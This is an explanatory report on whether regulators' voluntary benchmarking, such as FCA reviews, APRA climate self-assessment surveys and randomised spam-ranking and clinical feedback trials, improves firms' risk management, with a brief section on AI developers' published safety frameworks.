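# Whether voluntary benchmarking by regulators improves firms' risk management

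## What is regulator-shared benchmarking, and how is it meant to work?

Regulator-shared benchmarking is a method of supervision in which a regulator compares firms' practices with a published standard, or with each other, and shares the results with the firms, the public or both. It is voluntary when no law obliges a firm to take part or to reach a given score, even if the regulator has other powers over that firm. Regulators in finance, audit and rail apply it to risk management, which is a firm's work to identify what could go wrong, judge how bad it would be and prevent it. Regulators hope that firms will improve without being ordered to once they can see how they compare.

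It is hard to tell whether benchmarking improves firms' risk management without distinguishing between a better score, better practice and less harm. A firm can achieve any one of these without the others. For example, it can raise its score by rewriting its policies while its staff work as before, or it can adopt a sounder procedure to prevent an accident that would not have happened anyway.

### Three common forms

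A maturity model is a grid. Its rows are areas of risk management, such as leadership, training or incident investigation, and its columns are levels, from improvised to excellent. Each cell describes what an assessor would expect to see at a firm on that level. The idea comes from software engineering, where the Capability Maturity Model set out five levels. At the first, people react to events and write little down. At the second, local teams can repeat their own work, but each does it differently. At the third, the organisation has documented standard processes. At the fourth, managers use measurements to control those processes, and at the fifth, they keep improving them. ORR's *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019), which Britain's Office of Rail and Road applies to railway companies, adapts these levels to 26 criteria.

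In a sector survey, the regulator turns its published guidance into questions and asks firms to assess themselves against it. It then publishes the overall results, as the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority did for banks, insurers and pension funds in its *Climate Risk Self-Assessment Survey 2024*. Each firm can see how answers vary across its sector and which parts of the guidance other firms have found hard.

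For a range-of-practice report, the regulator looks at how a group of firms handle one risk and publishes what it saw, usually without naming the firms and often without scoring them. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), calls its version a thematic review. According to the FRC's *Audit Thematic Reviews*, the aims are to compare firms in one narrow area, find common weaknesses and share good practice.

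*Quality controls in benchmarks sector* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is a compact example. (The benchmarks in the title are financial indices and reference prices, not comparisons of firms.) Early in 2025 the FCA sent a short survey to ten firms that produce them, asking how they take on data suppliers, oversee data quality, respond to incidents, govern and check their own controls, and watch for new risks. Its staff then met the firms to clarify the answers. The FCA found some good arrangements at every firm, but practices varied and did not consistently add up to robust control. Much of the publication describes the better practices. For instance, some firms could trace each supplier's data to every index that used it, so they knew quickly which products were wrong when a supplier sent bad figures. The FCA named none of the firms and told senior managers only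 that they "may want to consider" the findings. The practices it described were optional, but the review examined how firms meet binding duties to manage these risks, under the FCA's principles on due care and risk systems and the UK Benchmarks Regulation.

### Four design choices

The forms differ most in who scores the firm. In a self-assessment the firm scores itself, which costs little and draws on people who know the operation. But those people have reasons to score it too highly, and may never have seen excellent practice at other firms. Inspectors can compare firms, but there are few inspectors. APRA received 149 responses to a survey that firms filled in themselves, while the FCA covered ten firms and followed up its questions in meetings.

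Validation, in which the regulator or another outsider checks the firm's self-assessment, is a separate choice. It can involve reading the documents the firm cites, interviewing staff below management level, or observing work in person. The score depends more on what the firm is willing to write about itself when the check is lighter.

The regulator also chooses who sees the results. It can show each firm's results only to that firm, show all firms an anonymous spread, or publish a league table with names. Firms risk less by answering candidly when results are private. Publishing results lets customers, investors and journalists apply pressure that the regulator cannot, but it also gives firms a reason to make their answers look better.

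The last choice is what follows from a bad result, which may be nothing, a conversation, closer supervision or an enforcement case. Regulators that benchmark tend to keep the consequences mild. ORR, for instance, writes that its model is not a compliance tool. HSF Kramer's *FCA findings on risk assessment processes and controls*, a law firm's summary of another FCA review, notes the FCA's express statement that good practice often goes beyond the legal minimum, so a firm that has not adopted all of it is not automatically in breach. It adds that the FCA will keep monitoring firms through its supervisory work. A firm deciding how frankly to answer will probably consider both statements, because a regulator cannot easily forget what it has learnt.

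These choices conflict. Attaching penalties to scores that firms give themselves encourages generous scoring, so a regulator that wants honest answers usually has to ease some of the pressure on firms.

### How a comparison could change a firm

In the simplest case, managers may believe that their controls are normal until benchmarking shows them that most of their peers do more. For this to work, the result must be new to the managers, they must believe it, and it must identify something specific enough to fix. Self-assessment provides little new information because the firm supplied the information about itself. It learns only where other firms stand and whatever its staff noticed while filling in the form.

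A firm that knows it is behind may still not know what to do, so benchmarking also gives it a free template. A maturity grid describes the next level up, and a range-of-practice report describes what better firms do. This helps only if good practice exists, the regulator has identified it correctly, and it transfers from one firm to another. The FCA's review suggests that transfer is complicated because choosing between practices can involve trade-offs. Some of the ten firms applied one standard set of controls to all their data, and others layered controls by type of data. The FCA thought that either might suit a given firm, though tailoring appeared to work better for those with indices across several asset classes. In a follow-up published in May 2026, it found that some firms handled calculation errors by numerical rule and others by judgement, and it saw weaknesses in both approaches.

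Risk staff may also know what is wrong but lack the money to fix it. A regulator's comparison gives them evidence to take to the board. This helps only if such staff exist, the result reaches whoever sets the budget, that person cares about the regulator's opinion, and the obstacle is money. If the obstacle is instead that a safer practice would delay a product while rivals press ahead, peer scores are a much weaker argument.

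The best evidence that embarrassment prompts firms to improve comes from outside ratings, which resemble benchmarking but usually come from private agencies. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied corporate environmental ratings that guide investors. They expected poor ratings to spur the firms that received them, especially where improvement was cheap or promised larger benefits. The working paper version, *Shamed and Able*, tested this prediction using a major rating agency's expansion of its coverage and data on more than 650 US firms, and found support for it. So for embarrassment to work, the remedy should be affordable, and outsiders whose opinion the managers value should be able to identify the firm. An anonymous range-of-practice report cannot shame a firm publicly, though a manager may recognise the firm in it and feel embarrassed.

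Embarrassment can also lose its force as a motive for improvement. Dutch drinking-water companies began comparing their performance through their own association in 1997, at first voluntarily, and the association published the results. *Drivers for performance improvement originating from the Dutch drinking water benchmark* lists the "personal honour" of directors among the forces that pushed companies to improve. Improvement later stalled, and the paper includes mandatory participation, growing financial pressure and the narrowing gap between companies' results among the causes. Coming last is less embarrassing when the results are close.

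Finally, a comparison can signal future rules. A firm that expects guidance to become binding may prefer to adapt early and at its own pace. APRA gave firms reason to expect this when, alongside its 2024 results, it announced a consultation on including climate risk in its binding standards. The signal works only if firms think the regulator has the power and the will to follow through, and can guess roughly what the rule will require. If they expect a rule but cannot guess its content, waiting may be cheaper. Improvement of this kind comes from the expected law as much as from the comparison, so a body with no prospect of legal powers could run an identical survey and achieve less.

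### How it can fail

Decoupling is the adoption of a policy on paper while daily work stays the same. Benchmarks are vulnerable to it because documents are easier to score than habits. The FCA found what looks like an example. Firms collected management information, the regular figures on errors and data quality that go to committees, but the regulator could not always see that the figures had influenced any decisions. In May 2026, when it looked at calculation controls, it again found little evidence that the figures led to changes. It fairly acknowledged that the cause might be poor record-keeping rather than a lack of action. Decoupling is hard to establish from outside because an assessor who sees a policy, a committee and a monthly report still has to find out whether the firm acted on them.

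Managing to the score is a different failure, in which a firm changes its work but in the wrong places. It moves effort from risks the benchmark leaves out to risks it covers, or works on whatever will most easily raise it to the next level. The temptation grows when the score has greater consequences, and when the benchmark stays the same for years, since firms learn which points are easy to earn. Revising the benchmark helps with the second problem but makes old and new scores hard to compare.

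Firms that learn they are above average may become complacent, even if their whole sector manages risk poorly. Scoring firms against a published standard reduces this danger, because even the leader can see how far it falls short. Evidence that good scores make firms relax is limited, though the idea is intuitive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) comes close, reporting that companies reduced their giving after a rating singled them out as generous. But the reduction may have had little to do with complacency. The researchers suspected that the label conflicted with the duty to maximise shareholder value, and that managers were wary of the scrutiny it brought. They also found that analysts and institutional investors penalised favourably rated firms, though more slowly.

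### From benchmark to harm avoided

Benchmarking makes people safer only if it raises firms' scores, higher scores reflect better practice, and better practice prevents harm, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Showing that a benchmark raises scores requires at least two rounds with the same firms and the same measure. Showing that scores reflect practice requires an independent check, such as an inspector watching the work, an auditor following a sample of decisions through the records, or an unannounced test. The evidence linking practice to harm is accidents, losses or breaches, adjusted for the amount of activity. Reported incidents can mislead, because a firm that gets better at noticing its mistakes will report more of them.

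The effect on severe harms is also hard to measure because they are rare. A hypothetical sector might average one serious accident every five years, with each accident independent of the others. That is an average of two per decade, but even if nothing improved, there would be about a 40 percent chance of seeing one or none. A benchmark that halved the risk would lower the average to one, so it would be hard to tell success from luck using a decade of records. Researchers then have to rely on near misses, or on separate evidence that the practice in question prevents accidents of that type.

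All three links also need a comparison with firms that were not benchmarked. Suppose benchmarked firms rise from 40 points to 50 over two years. If similar firms outside the programme rose from 40 to 47 over the same period, because of a new law or a scandal in the press, the benchmark can account for only three of the ten points. De Witte and Saal, in *Is a little sunshine all we need*, compared Dutch water companies before and after the published comparison began, and their results suggest that it raised productivity. But the companies had just been through years of argument over privatisation, and other regulatory initiatives followed, so a before-and-after study of one sector cannot fully separate the causes. Higher productivity also doesn't show that safety improved.

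If firms outside the benchmark read the published report and improve too, comparing them with benchmarked firms will understate the benchmark's effect. Sharkey and Bromley examined whether a firm's pollution depends on the share of its peers that a rating agency covers, as well as on its own rating. Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015) describes the finding as a spillover effect of ratings.

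Selection bias arises when the firms that take part differ from those that do not. Volunteers tend to be firms with good practices to show, or with staff to spare for a questionnaire, so their average score overstates the sector's. APRA warned of this bias in its own results. Selection can also create a false trend. Suppose four firms score 20, 40, 60 and 80, for an average of 50. If the weakest drops out before the next round and the other scores stay the same, the average rises to 60.

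Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. Any score reflects both the firm's lasting qualities and luck, such as which site the inspector visited or how strict the assessor was that day. The firms at the very bottom of a table tend to be weak firms that also had bad luck. Because that luck is unlikely to repeat, they will probably score higher next time without changing anything, and the firms at the top will probably score lower for the same reason. The same pattern would appear if the benchmark had spurred the low scorers to improve and made the high scorers complacent.

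Researchers can address this problem in two ways. The first is to look further back. In the research on corporate giving, the gap between the companies that would later count as generous and the rest had persisted for many years before the rating existed, so a single lucky year could not explain it. The second is to compare low scorers who saw their results with equally low scorers who did not. The cleanest version is an experiment in which the researcher scores every firm but returns the results to only a randomly chosen half. Luck, outside events and the keenness of volunteers then affect both halves alike.

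### AI developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Many rest on what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply stated safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, promised to publish one. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay below them, and hold back a model if they cannot, according to the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety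 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Developers revise their frameworks often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023. The frameworks are no longer wholly voluntary, because a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Outsiders still have few ways to check whether developers comply. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standardised external audits, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has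 kept them.

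## What do experiments find when organisations are shown how they compare?

The experiments most similar to benchmarking by regulators come from computer security and health care. In both fields, researchers measured the performance of organisations or professionals, told a randomly chosen group how they compared with others, and measured everyone again. Random choice removes the selection bias and regression to the mean that complicate most evidence on benchmarking. The average improvements were small, and in the security trials they came mainly from the worst performers.

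### Spam reports to 7,919 American organisations

He, Lee and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, used outgoing spam as a sign of weak security because outsiders cannot see how well a company protects its computers. More than 90 percent of spam comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, so an organisation that sends a lot of it probably has infected machines. Criminals can use the same machines to steal data or attack other networks. The researchers took daily counts from two blocklists, which record computers that send email to decoy addresses, and traced each computer to the organisation responsible for it, so no firm could improve its count by rewriting a policy.

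The researchers sorted 7,919 organisations by industry and network size, matched them in threes by past spam volume, and randomly assigned one of each three to each arm of the trial. The control group received nothing. Each organisation in the private-report group received emails at the end of January and March 2014 giving its spam volume, its rank within its industry and a list of its infected addresses. The public-report group received the same information, along with a notice that anyone could look up the results on a website. Comparing private reports with no reports isolates the effect of information, and comparing public with private reports isolates the effect of publicity.

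Across all organisations, neither public nor private reports had a statistically clear effect on spam between February and July 2014. The researchers then divided the organisations into four groups by how much spam they had sent before the trial. Public reports clearly reduced spam only in the group that had sent the most. Private reports did not clearly reduce it in any group over the full six months.

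| Change in spam compared with the control group (95 percent interval) | Private report | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations, six months | −1% (−13% to +12%) | −7% (−19% to +7%) |
| Highest quarter, six months | −6% (−18% to +8%) | −24% (−35% to −11%) |
| Highest quarter, February and April only | −13% (−25% to 0%) | −26% (−37% to −13%) |

The percentages are approximate conversions of He and colleagues' log-scale estimates from the version of their model that adjusts for broad industry.

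In *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, the university's account of the trial, Brooks writes that private reports had no effect and that the top 25 percent of spammers cut their spam by a third when the reports were public. The claim about private reports is too strong, because the six-month results are compatible with anything from an 18 percent cut to an 8 percent rise among the heaviest senders. In the two months after the emails, private reports reduced these organisations' spam by 13 to 16 percent in the models that adjust for industry. That result was only marginally significant in one of those models and not significant without the adjustment. Private reports may therefore have had a small effect that faded quickly.

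The size of the public effect is also uncertain. The table shows a cut in spam of about a quarter, and adjusting for industry in other ways gives nearly the same answer. But the paper's text contradicts the table, putting the public group's spam at only about 30 percent of the control group's, a cut of 70 percent. The researchers probably meant a cut of about 30 percent. Their equation treats a public report as a private report with publicity added, so the public figure in the table may measure only the extra effect of publicity. Adding the effect of the private report would then bring the total to around 30 percent, close to the third that Brooks reports. But the note to their results describes both figures as differences from the control group, which would leave the total at a quarter. Brooks was describing the published version of the trial, *How Would Information Disclosure Influence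 Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016), which added machine learning methods and again found a significant reduction among large spammers.

This ambiguity affects the case for making reports public. If both figures are differences from the control group, the paper's main results do not directly test public reports against private ones. The confidence intervals for the 24 percent and 6 percent cuts overlap, and the fact that only one cut is statistically significant does not prove that the two differ.

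A subgroup result deserves some suspicion when the overall result is unclear, since researchers who divide their data in enough ways will eventually find an effect. Here, He and colleagues hypothesised that heavy spammers would respond most, because their problems are easier to find and because being at the bottom of a ranking is more embarrassing than being in the middle. They also ran the analysis as if the trial had begun in June or July 2013, before anyone had received an email, and found no effect. Using the second blocklist, or counting infected machines instead of spam, gave similar results to the main analysis. However, the heaviest group starts at only about 48 recorded messages a month. In the group just below it, the estimates imply that public reports raised spam by about 15 percent, though the paper does not test whether that rise could be due to chance.

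Few outsiders seem to have looked at the results. The website had 2,370 visitors, and 79 percent of them arrived by direct links, which the researchers take to be the links in their own emails. The organisations were therefore probably reacting to the chance that customers would look, or to the embarrassment of a poor rank, rather than to lost business.

Less spam benefits the people who would have received it, but it is weaker evidence of better security, because a firm can disconnect an infected machine without fixing the weakness that let the infection in. He and colleagues also warn that criminals may have moved from the publicised organisations to others. If so, some of the spam moved with them, and any that moved to the control group made the measured benefit too large.

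Organisations may also have influenced their competitors. Spam levels within an industry ended up closer together among organisations that received reports than in the control group, but by 2 percent at most. If organisations in the control group copied competitors that had received reports, the trial understates the reports' effect. In the months right after the emails, reports had more effect in industries dominated by a few large companies, perhaps because those companies had more profit to spend on security. That pattern was not statistically significant over six months.

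### Emails and a public website in Asia

Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, ran a similar trial in 2017 on 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. They measured phishing websites, which imitate trusted organisations such as banks to trick visitors into giving away passwords or money, as well as spam. In July, September and November they emailed a randomly chosen half of the firms their results, their rank among their peers and a link to a website where anyone could search for the same information. The other half received nothing. No group received only a private report, so the trial cannot separate the effect of information from that of publicity.

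The emails reached 565 of the 631 firms in the treatment group, and Zhuang and colleagues compared those with their 565 matched controls. About two in five firms that received the emails opened them. Spam fell by about 13 percent relative to the control group according to one blocklist, with an interval from almost nothing to 24 percent, but did not change according to the other. This disagreement weakens the result, though the second blocklist was less likely to detect an improvement because it had recorded spam at only about 22 percent of the firms before the trial, compared with about 40 percent for the first.

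The reduction was again larger among firms that had sent spam before the trial. For these firms, the first blocklist shows a fall of about 35 percent and the second a fall of about 12 percent, though the second result was only marginally significant. Part of this could be regression to the mean, because the researchers selected the treated firms in this subset for their earlier spam and then added the matched controls. If the controls' earlier figures were less extreme, they would tend to fall less.

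The effect also seems to have been brief. The first and second emails were each associated with a statistically significant reduction of around 15 percent on the first blocklist, but the third was associated with a reduction of only about 7 percent, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that firms had stopped paying attention. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect declined, but they don't suggest that repeating the same message makes it more effective.

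Phishing did not fall overall. *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the trial, explains why firms might treat spam and phishing differently. A computer that sends spam is often infected, and whoever controls it may be able to steal the firm's own data, so the firm protects itself by cleaning it. A phishing site mainly harms the people who visit it. If the firm rents out web space, the site's owner may also be a paying customer, and the firm's terms of service may make customers responsible for security. Zhuang and colleagues add that hosting companies faced little legal liability and were reluctant to censor what customers uploaded.

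A simpler explanation is that the trial missed a moderate effect, which could easily have happened because only 124 firms in the two groups hosted a phishing site during the study. The explanation based on incentives has some support, because phishing fell among firms that were neither internet providers nor web hosts, and not among those that were. But the evidence for that fall was marginal. Zhuang and colleagues also point to six treated firms, out of 46 with phishing sites in one of their data sources, that removed all of those sites soon after first opening an email or visiting the website. Some of the sites would have disappeared anyway, and the researchers give no matching figure for the control group.

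### Published rankings without random assignment

Some of the same researchers had earlier published rankings of the worst spammers on a website called SpamRankings.net. Tang, Linden and colleagues (2012), in *Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security*, used them for a quasi-experiment, in which researchers choose who receives a treatment, but not at random. They published results for organisations in some of eight countries, used organisations in the others for comparison, and estimated that publication reduced spam by about 16 percent. They also found that the more spam the top spammer sent, the less likely other organisations were to reduce theirs, possibly because the comparison reassured them.

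Tang and Whinston (2020), in *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management?*, studied rankings that named the ten organisations with the most spam in each of four countries. Both named and unnamed organisations in those countries reduced spam more than organisations in similar countries did, and the named ones reduced it most. Tang and Whinston attribute the fall among unnamed organisations mainly to greater awareness, and the larger fall among named ones mainly to concern for reputation.

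These studies are weaker evidence than the randomised trials because the countries with rankings may have differed from the others in ways that affect spam. Tang and colleagues published results only for organisations in North America and Europe, where they had the public relations contacts to attract attention. There were also so few countries that a single event in one of them, such as the police shutting down a botnet that had infected many computers there, could look like an effect of the rankings.

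Spam volumes fluctuate dramatically from month to month, so regression to the mean could also explain some of the larger reduction among the ten organisations named as the worst. The American trial avoids this problem because its control group included equally heavy spammers that nobody had contacted.

### Feedback in health care

Researchers have tested comparative feedback far more often on doctors than on companies. In audit and feedback, someone measures an aspect of a professional's work, such as the share of patients who receive a recommended treatment, compares it with a standard, and gives the professional the result. The main reviews of this evidence come from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research.

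An earlier Cochrane review of 140 randomised trials found a median improvement of 4.3 percentage points in compliance with recommended practice, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. An improvement of that size would, for example, raise the share of patients receiving a recommended treatment from 60 percent to 64.3 percent. The middle half of the results fell between 0.5 and 16 percentage points. A quarter of the interventions had a relatively large benefit, and another quarter had no effect or made practice worse.

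The latest update, Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), covers 292 trials from searches up to June 2020. The median improvement was 2.7 points (interquartile range 0 to 8.6). A separate analysis that gave more weight to larger trials found an average improvement of 6.2 points (95 percent interval 4.1 to 8.2). Cochrane rated the certainty of that average as moderate and judged 39 percent of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

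The two reviews calculated their medians differently, so the fall from 4.3 to 2.7 does not show that feedback has become less effective. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, 2012) used each trial's main outcomes and weighted the trials by the number of professionals involved, whereas the update collected results for every practice the feedback targeted. In both reviews, the typical benefit is small and results vary widely.

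The small benefit may not be due to feedback alone. More than half of the trial arms in the update also included education for clinicians, and 15 percent included reminders. Trials with more of these additions tended to find larger effects. A regulator that sends out scores without training or other help would therefore probably see a smaller benefit than the trial average.

Cochrane found larger effects when:

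- performance was poor to begin with;
- the feedback covered an individual's own work and not a team's;
- it compared the recipient with top performers or a benchmark;
- a respected local colleague was involved;
- it used interactive formats, such as a conversation as well as a written report;
- someone helped the recipient to engage with the results;
- it came with a specific plan for improvement.

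Comparing recipients with the average of all their peers was not significantly linked to larger effects. This suggests that regulators may do less good by publishing the sector average than by describing what the best firms do.

Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, and trials that included an action plan may have differed in other ways from trials that did not. Such comparisons can be unstable. For example, the earlier review linked repeated feedback to larger effects, but the update linked it to smaller ones. Trials that tested two kinds of feedback directly against each other provide stronger evidence. They favour comparing recipients with their peers over giving no comparison, as well as designs that help recipients identify the most important problems and act on them.

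Many trials tested feedback in a basic form. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, a re-analysis of 62 trials from the earlier review, found that 47 percent delivered feedback only once and 61 percent included no explicit goal or action plan. Well-designed feedback might therefore do better than the median.

There is less evidence on persuading doctors to stop doing something. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies in which feedback targeted low-value care, meaning tests and treatments that bring patients little benefit. Feedback appeared to reduce the odds of such care by 18 percent, but the interval ran from a 33 percent reduction to no change, and the certainty was low. Results varied so much between studies that a new trial could plausibly find an increase. Better risk management often requires a firm to stop or delay something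 profitable, so these studies may be a closer parallel than trials that encourage doctors to prescribe a recommended drug.

### Private and public reports on hospitals

Feedback to doctors is usually private, so it provides little evidence about the effect of publicity. The best-known comparison of private and public reports on hospitals is *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003). The researchers studied 24 Wisconsin hospitals that appeared in a public report on their performance, and randomly assigned other hospitals in the state to receive either a private report or no report. They then asked all three groups what they were doing to improve. Hospitals in the public report were doing more, especially in areas where they had scored poorly.

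*Hospital Performance Reports*, a 2005 follow-up by the same researchers, found that publication had improved results in the clinical area the report covered. The hospitals' market share did not change significantly, though interviews with local people suggested that the report had affected the hospitals' reputations. As with the spam website, managers seem to have responded to the prospect of embarrassment without losing customers.

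However, hospitals were not randomly assigned to public rather than private reports. Those in the public report all came from one part of Wisconsin, so they may have differed from the rest in their patients, their competitors or the pressure they faced from local employers. The survey also relied on hospitals' own accounts of their improvement work.

In *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 86 Ontario hospital corporations to two groups. They published one group's results in January 2004 and the other's in September 2005, and compared the care the groups gave between those dates. Early publication raised a combined measure of recommended care by an estimated 1.5 percentage points for heart attacks (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1) and 0.6 points for heart failure (−4.5 to 5.7). Neither change was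 statistically significant.

Publicity may still help. Both intervals include the 2.7-point median effect that Cochrane found for feedback in general, so the trial could have missed an effect of that size. The trial also compared early with late publication and had no group that received only a private report.

Tu and colleagues did find that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, with an interval from 0.1 to 4.9. Such a reduction would matter far more than a small change in recommended care. But the reduction is hard to explain because the measured care had barely changed, and deaths from heart failure did not differ significantly. Hospitals may have improved in ways the indicators missed, or the result may be due to chance. Either way, a combined score for good practice can be a poor guide to how many people are harmed.

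Publicity probably adds some pressure on poor performers, as the American spam trial and the Wisconsin study found. But the one trial that randomly assigned hospitals to early or late publication found no clear improvement in care across the system. None of these studies shows how publicity affects candour, because the organisations did not score themselves.

### What carries over to risk management

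These experiments measured practice or harm directly. Spam counts came from outside observers and hospital results from patient records, so an organisation could not easily improve its figures by adopting a policy and then ignoring it. Benchmarks of risk management, however, usually score documents and processes, and many rely on self-assessment. The trials give some reason to expect that comparison can change behaviour, but they cannot show that a rise in a maturity score reflects such a change.

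The spam reports also listed the infected addresses, so organisations knew exactly what to fix and a technician could start work the same day. A firm that learns its incident investigations are at level two of five has to work out what is wrong, agree on a remedy and find the money for it. A benchmark with specific findings and an action plan would be closer to what worked in health care, though it would mean more work for the regulator's staff.

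University researchers ran the spam trials without a regulator, so the results could understate or overstate the effect of benchmarking by a regulator. The researchers emailed contacts who were often technical staff, and many firms in Asia never opened the messages. A letter from a regulator is more likely to reach the board, and the firm has to consider what the regulator might do next. But the researchers could not punish firms, so firms had little reason to manage appearances. Neither trial tested how a firm behaves when the body that compares it with others may later inspect or fine it.

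The spam trials also differ from voluntary benchmarking in who takes part. The researchers chose the organisations and let them opt out, so the reports reached the worst performers too, and the benefits were concentrated among them. A voluntary benchmark that attracts mainly good performers would therefore achieve less, even if comparison works as well on risk management as it did on spam.

Benchmarking may work best where firms already have their own reasons to reduce a risk. Firms in the Asian trial reduced a problem that threatened their own systems, but web hosts did not respond to being compared on phishing, where the victims were strangers and the source of the harm was a paying customer. This is weak evidence because the number of cases was small. If the pattern holds, regulators may need legal duties or liability to reduce risks that fall mostly on outsiders, as many of the severe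 risks from AI models would.

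## Did Australian financial firms improve after their regulator's surveys?

The closest real case of voluntary benchmarking by a regulator comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which published guidance on managing climate risk in 2021 and asked firms to score themselves against it in 2022 and again in 2024. Most large firms gave themselves higher scores the second time. But APRA did not check the answers, and too much else changed in those two years to attribute the gains to the survey.

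### The guidance and the two surveys

Climate risk here means the risk of financial loss from climate change. For example, storms can damage the homes that secure a bank's mortgages, new policies can make a coal mine worthless, and investors can sue a firm that ignored either danger.

The guidance grew out of an earlier survey of 38 large firms. The firms wanted clearer expectations from the regulator and examples of better practice, according to *Climate risk self-assessment survey*, APRA's report on its 2022 survey. APRA responded in November 2021 with a practice guide, CPG 229. *APRA finalises climate change guide* (Dastoor, 2021) reports that the guide created no new obligations. APRA's chair said that it did not "prescribe any particular way of doing things" because the firms were so diverse (The Market Online, 2021). However, Money Management quotes APRA as saying that the guide would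 help firms comply with existing requirements, including CPS 220, its binding standard on risk management. A firm that ignored the guide might therefore have found it harder to show that it was meeting the binding standard.

The first survey ran from March to May 2022 and was open to medium and large firms. APRA received 60 responses covering 64 institutions, or 81 percent of those whose failure could affect the wider financial system. Taking part was voluntary, but firms had to give their names, and APRA planned to use the answers in its supervision.

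Most questions were multiple choice, with answers running from least to most mature. The answers on board oversight ran from no oversight of climate risk to oversight at least once a month. Those on scenario analysis, in which a firm estimates how it would fare under a particular climate future, ran from no plans to three or more completed analyses. APRA told firms to count only practices they had formally adopted and documented, which stopped them from claiming credit for good intentions. But many questions still measured how often a board met or how many analyses a firm had done, and a firm could score well on these without the meetings or analyses changing any decision.

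APRA scored each firm out of 100 by giving every answer a value, averaging the values within four topics, and weighting the topics equally. There were 13 questions on risk management, seven on governance and strategy, four on metrics and targets, and three on disclosure, which is what the firm tells the public. Each disclosure question was therefore worth about 8.3 points and each risk management question about 1.9, so improving one disclosure answer would raise a firm's score more than improving four risk management answers by the same amount. There may have been only two disclosure questions, worth 12.5 points each. APRA gives the total number of questions as 26, but its breakdown adds up to 27, and the 2022 questionnaire has only two on disclosure.

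Firms received their results through published reports. The 2022 report gave average scores by sector and topic, the share of firms choosing various answers, and the full questionnaire. The 2024 report added charts showing each firm as an unnamed dot. Neither report mentions private feedback to individual firms or lists the points for each answer, so a firm could work out only roughly how it compared with others.

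Even this rough comparison could put some pressure on firms. Actuaries Digital's *Industry climate risk practices self-assessment* advised firms that wanted to limit scrutiny to compare themselves with their peers and avoid being outliers, though it said that protecting the business was a better reason to act. A firm that only wants to avoid scrutiny will try to catch up if it is behind, but will have little reason to do better than average.

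### What changed between 2022 and 2024

APRA launched the second survey in April 2024 and invited smaller firms too. The 149 responses covered more than half of the firms in scope. To compare the two years, APRA used only large firms' answers and scored both sets the same way.

| Large firms | Approximate score in 2022 | Change in average score by 2024 | Approximate change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
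| Banks | 56 | +18% | +10 |
| Insurers | 53 | +3.5% | +2 |
| Pension trustees | 65 | +1.4% | +1 |

The percentages come from APRA. The 2022 scores are simple averages of the four topic scores that APRA published that year, and the last column applies the percentages to them. Both are approximate because APRA may have used a slightly different set of questions when it rescored the 2022 answers.

More than three quarters of the large firms that answered both surveys improved. Scores fell at 24 percent of the firms that had scored at least 50 in 2022 and at 21 percent of those that had scored less. Neither complacency nor regression to the mean seems to have had a strong effect, because either would have made high scorers decline much more often than low scorers. This is a crude test because it ignores how far each firm's score moved.

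The answers also suggest that firms found it easier to set up oversight than to change how they worked. In 2024, 97 percent of boards oversaw climate risk. But for each part of the risk management framework that APRA asked about, such as policies or business plans, no more than 20 percent of firms had fully built in climate risk. About one in six firms did not know how vulnerable they were to either of two climate scenarios.

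There was a similar gap in 2022, when 80 percent of boards regularly oversaw climate risk but only 48 percent of firms, and 18 percent of banks, regularly assessed its potential impact. APRA also found that some firms had set climate targets for 2030 or 2050 but did not consider climate risk over those periods in their strategic planning. This looks like decoupling, but it may only be a matter of timing, since APRA suggests that firms set up committees and assign responsibilities before they develop the tools.

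### Why two sectors' averages barely moved

A sector's average score can barely change even when most of its firms improve, if the few that decline fall further than the others rise. Suppose ten firms each start at 60. If eight gain three points and two lose eight points, 80 percent of the firms have improved, but the average has risen only 1.3 percent, to 60.8.

APRA's figures may also cover slightly different groups of firms. The share of firms that improved combines all three sectors and counts only firms that answered both surveys. The sector averages seem to include every large firm that answered either survey, so they could have changed because firms joined or left. Because banks improved so much, declines may have been more common among insurers and pension trustees than the combined figure suggests.

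Falling disclosure scores explain much of the weak growth in overall scores among large insurers and large pension trustees. Large banks improved on disclosure, but APRA reports that the average disclosure score fell by around ten points in each of these two sectors. Disclosure makes up a quarter of the total, so a ten-point fall takes 2.5 points off the overall score. If disclosure had stayed level, insurers would have gained more than four points instead of about two, and trustees more than three instead of about one.

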